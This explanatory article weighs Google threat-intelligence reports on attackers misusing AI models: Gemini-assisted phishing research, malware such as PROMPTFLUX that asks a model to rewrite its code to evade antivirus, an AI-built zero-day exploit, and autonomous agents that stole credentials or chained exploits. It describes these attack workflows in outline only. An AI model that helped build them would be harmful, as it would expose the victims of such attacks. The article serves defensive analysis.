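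Attackers can do much more harm just by working faster, even if they learn nothing new. In a hypothetical case, a hacker spends 40 hours a week on phishing, takes 24 minutes to draft each message and fools 3 percent of recipients. That makes 100 messages and three victims a week. If a chatbot halves the drafting time, the messages are no more convincing and Gmail stops the same share of them, the hacker can send 200 messages and get six victims.

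The gain shrinks if drafting is only part of the work. Suppose 12 of the 24 minutes go into researching the recipient, which the chatbot doesn't help with. Each message then takes 18 minutes, and the hacker gets four victims instead of six. The success rate could also fall, since more mail gives Google's filters more to recognize.

This hacker's success rate hasn't changed, but up to twice as many people have lost their passwords. GTIG did not say whether it had looked at rates or totals, so it is unclear whether it would say the hacker had become better at bypassing Google's defenses.

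### Compared with what?

Without Gemini, the attackers would still have had search engines, other companies' chatbots and free tools from GitHub, so a transcript alone can't show how much more capable Gemini made them.

Whether Gemini made an attacker more capable can depend on what it is compared with. A hacker who gets a working script from Gemini in a minute may have saved an hour of searching, but may have been able to get the same script just as quickly from ChatGPT. In that case AI helped the hacker, but having Gemini in particular made no difference, and a refusal from Gemini would have delayed the hacker only for the moment it takes to switch to another chatbot.

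GTIG occasionally compared Gemini's answers with what was already available. When North Korean hackers asked about South Korean nuclear plants, it noted that Gemini gave only facts that were easy to find online. It made no such comparison for the requests about Google's products. Gemini could mainly save labor on the Chrome infostealer. The gain from a Gmail script is harder to judge, because the North Korean group that wanted one may not have had a tool like the Iranian HYPERSCRAPE.

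A proper experiment would give hackers of similar skill the same task, half of them with Gemini and half without. Google can't run that experiment on real attackers such as North Korean spies. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, proposed estimating how much a model reduces the time, money and expertise needed for each stage of an attack. They argue that these requirements have mostly limited sophisticated attacks to well-resourced groups, so AI is most dangerous where it makes a demanding stage easy.

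They began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which GTIG had catalogued. Their examples include research on phishing Gmail users and automated theft from compromised Gmail accounts, so the collection clearly overlaps with the data behind the January study. The figure gives a rough idea of the scale, which GTIG did not report in January, but it may not be the exact total because the examples also include business email fraud that GTIG knew about from other sources.

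Using this collection and records of past attacks, the researchers chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing and malware, and divided them into stages, from scouting the target to stealing the data. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that hold attackers back most, by drawing on Mandiant's records of real intrusions and asking experts to estimate the relative resources each stage took in past cases. The remaining step is to test how far a model reduces the resources needed to get through a bottleneck, compared with a person or with software that doesn't use AI. An analyst applying this to the phishing example would first ask whether drafting or research takes up most of the 24 minutes.

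Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking puzzles from the company Pattern Labs. The model worked alone and could issue up to 30 commands per puzzle. It solved 11:

| Difficulty | Puzzles | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | 8 | 4 |
| Medium | 28 | 4 |
| Hard | 12 | 1 |

The model did best at avoiding detection, with a success rate of 40 percent, and worst at exploiting software flaws, with about 6 percent. It often got the syntax of commands wrong or kept trying small variations of an approach that had failed. The researchers concluded, as GTIG had, that models of the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

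This is only modest support for GTIG, because both teams belong to Google and they shared data. The researchers also reported how many puzzles Gemini solved, rather than how much time or money it would save an attacker, and none of their three types of puzzle involved writing phishing messages. The results show that Gemini 2.0 Flash was poor at hacking on its own, but not how much it would have helped a human attacker, such as a North Korean programmer who needed one function rewritten.

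### What GTIG found later

Since January 2025, GTIG has reported more advanced uses of AI:

| Reported | Case | Model | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Windows computers |
| November 2025 | PROMPTSTEAL, used by APT28 | Qwen | Ukraine |
| February 2026 | UNC6418's phishing campaign | Gemini, for research | Accounts linked to Ukraine and the defense sector; email providers not named |
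| May 2026 | Exploit for an unknown flaw | Unknown, probably not Gemini | An open-source administration tool |
| September 2026 | Credential theft in under six hours | An unnamed AI coding chatbot | Thousands of credentials; services not named |
| November 2026 | "Fully automated" attack | Several unnamed models | French websites |

These cases are relevant to GTIG's broader conclusion that AI made attackers faster without giving them new abilities. They cannot show that the 2024 requests about Gmail, Chrome or account verification succeeded, because they came later, most involved other or unidentified models, and none is known to have targeted a Google product.

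### Malware that calls a model

Google opened its November 2025 study by saying that attackers were no longer using AI just for productivity, and cited malware that calls a language model while running. But it still described the misuse in prompts people had typed into Gemini as productivity use, as it had in January.

The PROMPTFLUX malware prompts Gemini for new code to help it avoid antivirus software. One version requests a rewrite of the entire program every hour. GTIG found the malware in June 2025 and could not link it to a known group, though its file names resembled those that profit-seeking criminals use. The malware was unfinished. Its author had disabled the function that would update the program, and GTIG saw no sign that it could compromise a victim's computer or network.

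There are good reasons to doubt that Gemini added much. Malware authors were writing programs that alter their own code long before language models existed. PROMPTFLUX also depends on Google's servers, and Google disabled the assets behind it. Rewritten malware is useful only if it still works, and GTIG did not report that any of Gemini's versions had run successfully or evaded antivirus software. GTIG presented the malware mainly as an early sign of what attackers would try next.

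PROMPTSTEAL was a more serious case because APT28 used it in live operations. But the commands it requested from Qwen only collected information about the computer and copied documents, which ordinary malware does without AI. Using Qwen probably helped by keeping the commands out of the program's code, where antivirus software might recognize them.

Two other cases in the study give more evidence about Gemini's effect. TEMP.Zagros, the Iranian group that exposed its control server to Google, used Gemini for research to support its shift from public hacking tools to writing its own malware. GTIG called this shift "an evolution in the group's capability". A suspected Chinese group used Gemini to help it attack cloud services and other systems it did not know well.

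These groups were attempting things that were new to them, though others had done them before. GTIG did not establish that they needed Gemini. Gemini refused some of TEMP.Zagros's requests, and both groups could have learned from manuals. But GTIG's claims about beginners became stronger. In January it said that AI helped them develop tools more quickly, and by November it said that AI gave them the chance to develop "sophisticated tooling" whatever their technical ability.

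### From a Gemini search to a phishing campaign

In February 2026, Google wrote that government-backed hackers and influence campaigns had not yet achieved breakthroughs "that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". This is a much higher bar than "novel capabilities", and an attacker could gain a good deal from AI without meeting it.

The February study also connected some Gemini use to real attacks. UNC6418, a group that GTIG has not attributed to any country, used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, GTIG saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign. The link was weaker for Temp.HEX, a Chinese group that used Gemini and other AI tools to gather information on people in Pakistan and elsewhere. GTIG did not see the group attack those people, but the group soon pursued similar targets in Pakistan.

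UNC6418 used Gemini to prepare its phishing, but a search engine might have found the same addresses. GTIG also didn't report whether anyone fell for the phishing.

### An exploit built with AI

The May 2026 study fits less well with the idea that AI only saves time. Google reported that criminals had an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computers, though the attacker still needed a valid password. GTIG warned the maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

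GTIG had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped the criminals both find the flaw and write the exploit. The code looked like a textbook example, with many explanatory comments and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These are good signs that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that one helped find the flaw. To support that second claim, GTIG argued that the flaw was a logic error, which language models are good at spotting and conventional scanners often miss.

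People also find zero-days without AI, so the exploit was not a new kind of attack. But AI may have given these criminals a new ability if they could not have found the flaw without it. GTIG did not say whether they had found other zero-days before.

The same study reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to an AI model to analyze known flaws and test exploits for them. GTIG did not name the model, but judged that the resulting collection of exploits "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance". A human expert could presumably do each of these tasks, but doing thousands of them gives the group more exploits to choose from. The January distinction between productivity and capability doesn't capture this well, because doing more of the same work can make a group more capable.

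### Agents

By September, attackers were giving more of the work to AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) describes a suspected profit-seeking attacker who had broken into an organization's cloud systems. From there, the attacker used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to run agents that searched for vulnerable systems and collected credentials. The agents fixed errors and changed internet addresses without an operator. They compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours.

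According to CyberInsider, GTIG considered the campaign important for its speed and independence, since the hacking techniques were not new. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* added that attacks of this speed and scale usually come from larger groups with more resources. The case is therefore good evidence of faster work and probably of less skill being needed, although GTIG did not identify the attacker or compare the campaign with an earlier one by the same person.

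John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, went further in a statement to the press, saying it was safe to assume that all threat actors were using AI and that their operations had benefited. This may be true, but it is an assumption that covers many attackers whose prompts Google never sees. Criminals do seem to think AI is worth paying for. Mitchell reported that underground prices for stolen accounts with Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools had more than doubled on average in 2026, though some buyers may simply want cheap access to an expensive service.

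Gemini had a smaller role in the September findings. A Chinese espionage group tried to use it to design a system that would scan and study targets automatically. The group got no further than trying to build it, and Google disabled the group's assets. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that another Chinese group, UNC6508, apparently ran a downloadable model on cloud systems it had broken into, where no AI company could monitor its prompts. If more groups do this, Gemini conversations will become less useful for judging what attackers gain from AI.

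GTIG said in September that it had not seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets, but it reported one ten weeks later. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that GTIG named exploit_agent. When a software maker releases a security fix, the system works out which flaw the fix repairs, writes an exploit and launches it against sites that may not have updated yet. It combines leading commercial models with others that run on the attackers' own machines. GTIG believes this was the first attack in which AI handled every stage of the intrusion, though people still had to build the system and give it access to the models.

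Skilled hackers have long studied security fixes to find the flaws they repair, so exploit_agent automates a known method. Its speed matters because website owners need time to install updates. But automation also produces many failures. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written many of them.

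GTIG did see a rise in successful attacks. According to Otto, it counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and a monthly average of eight in 2025. AI may well have contributed, but the count does not separate flaws attackers found with a model from those found without one.
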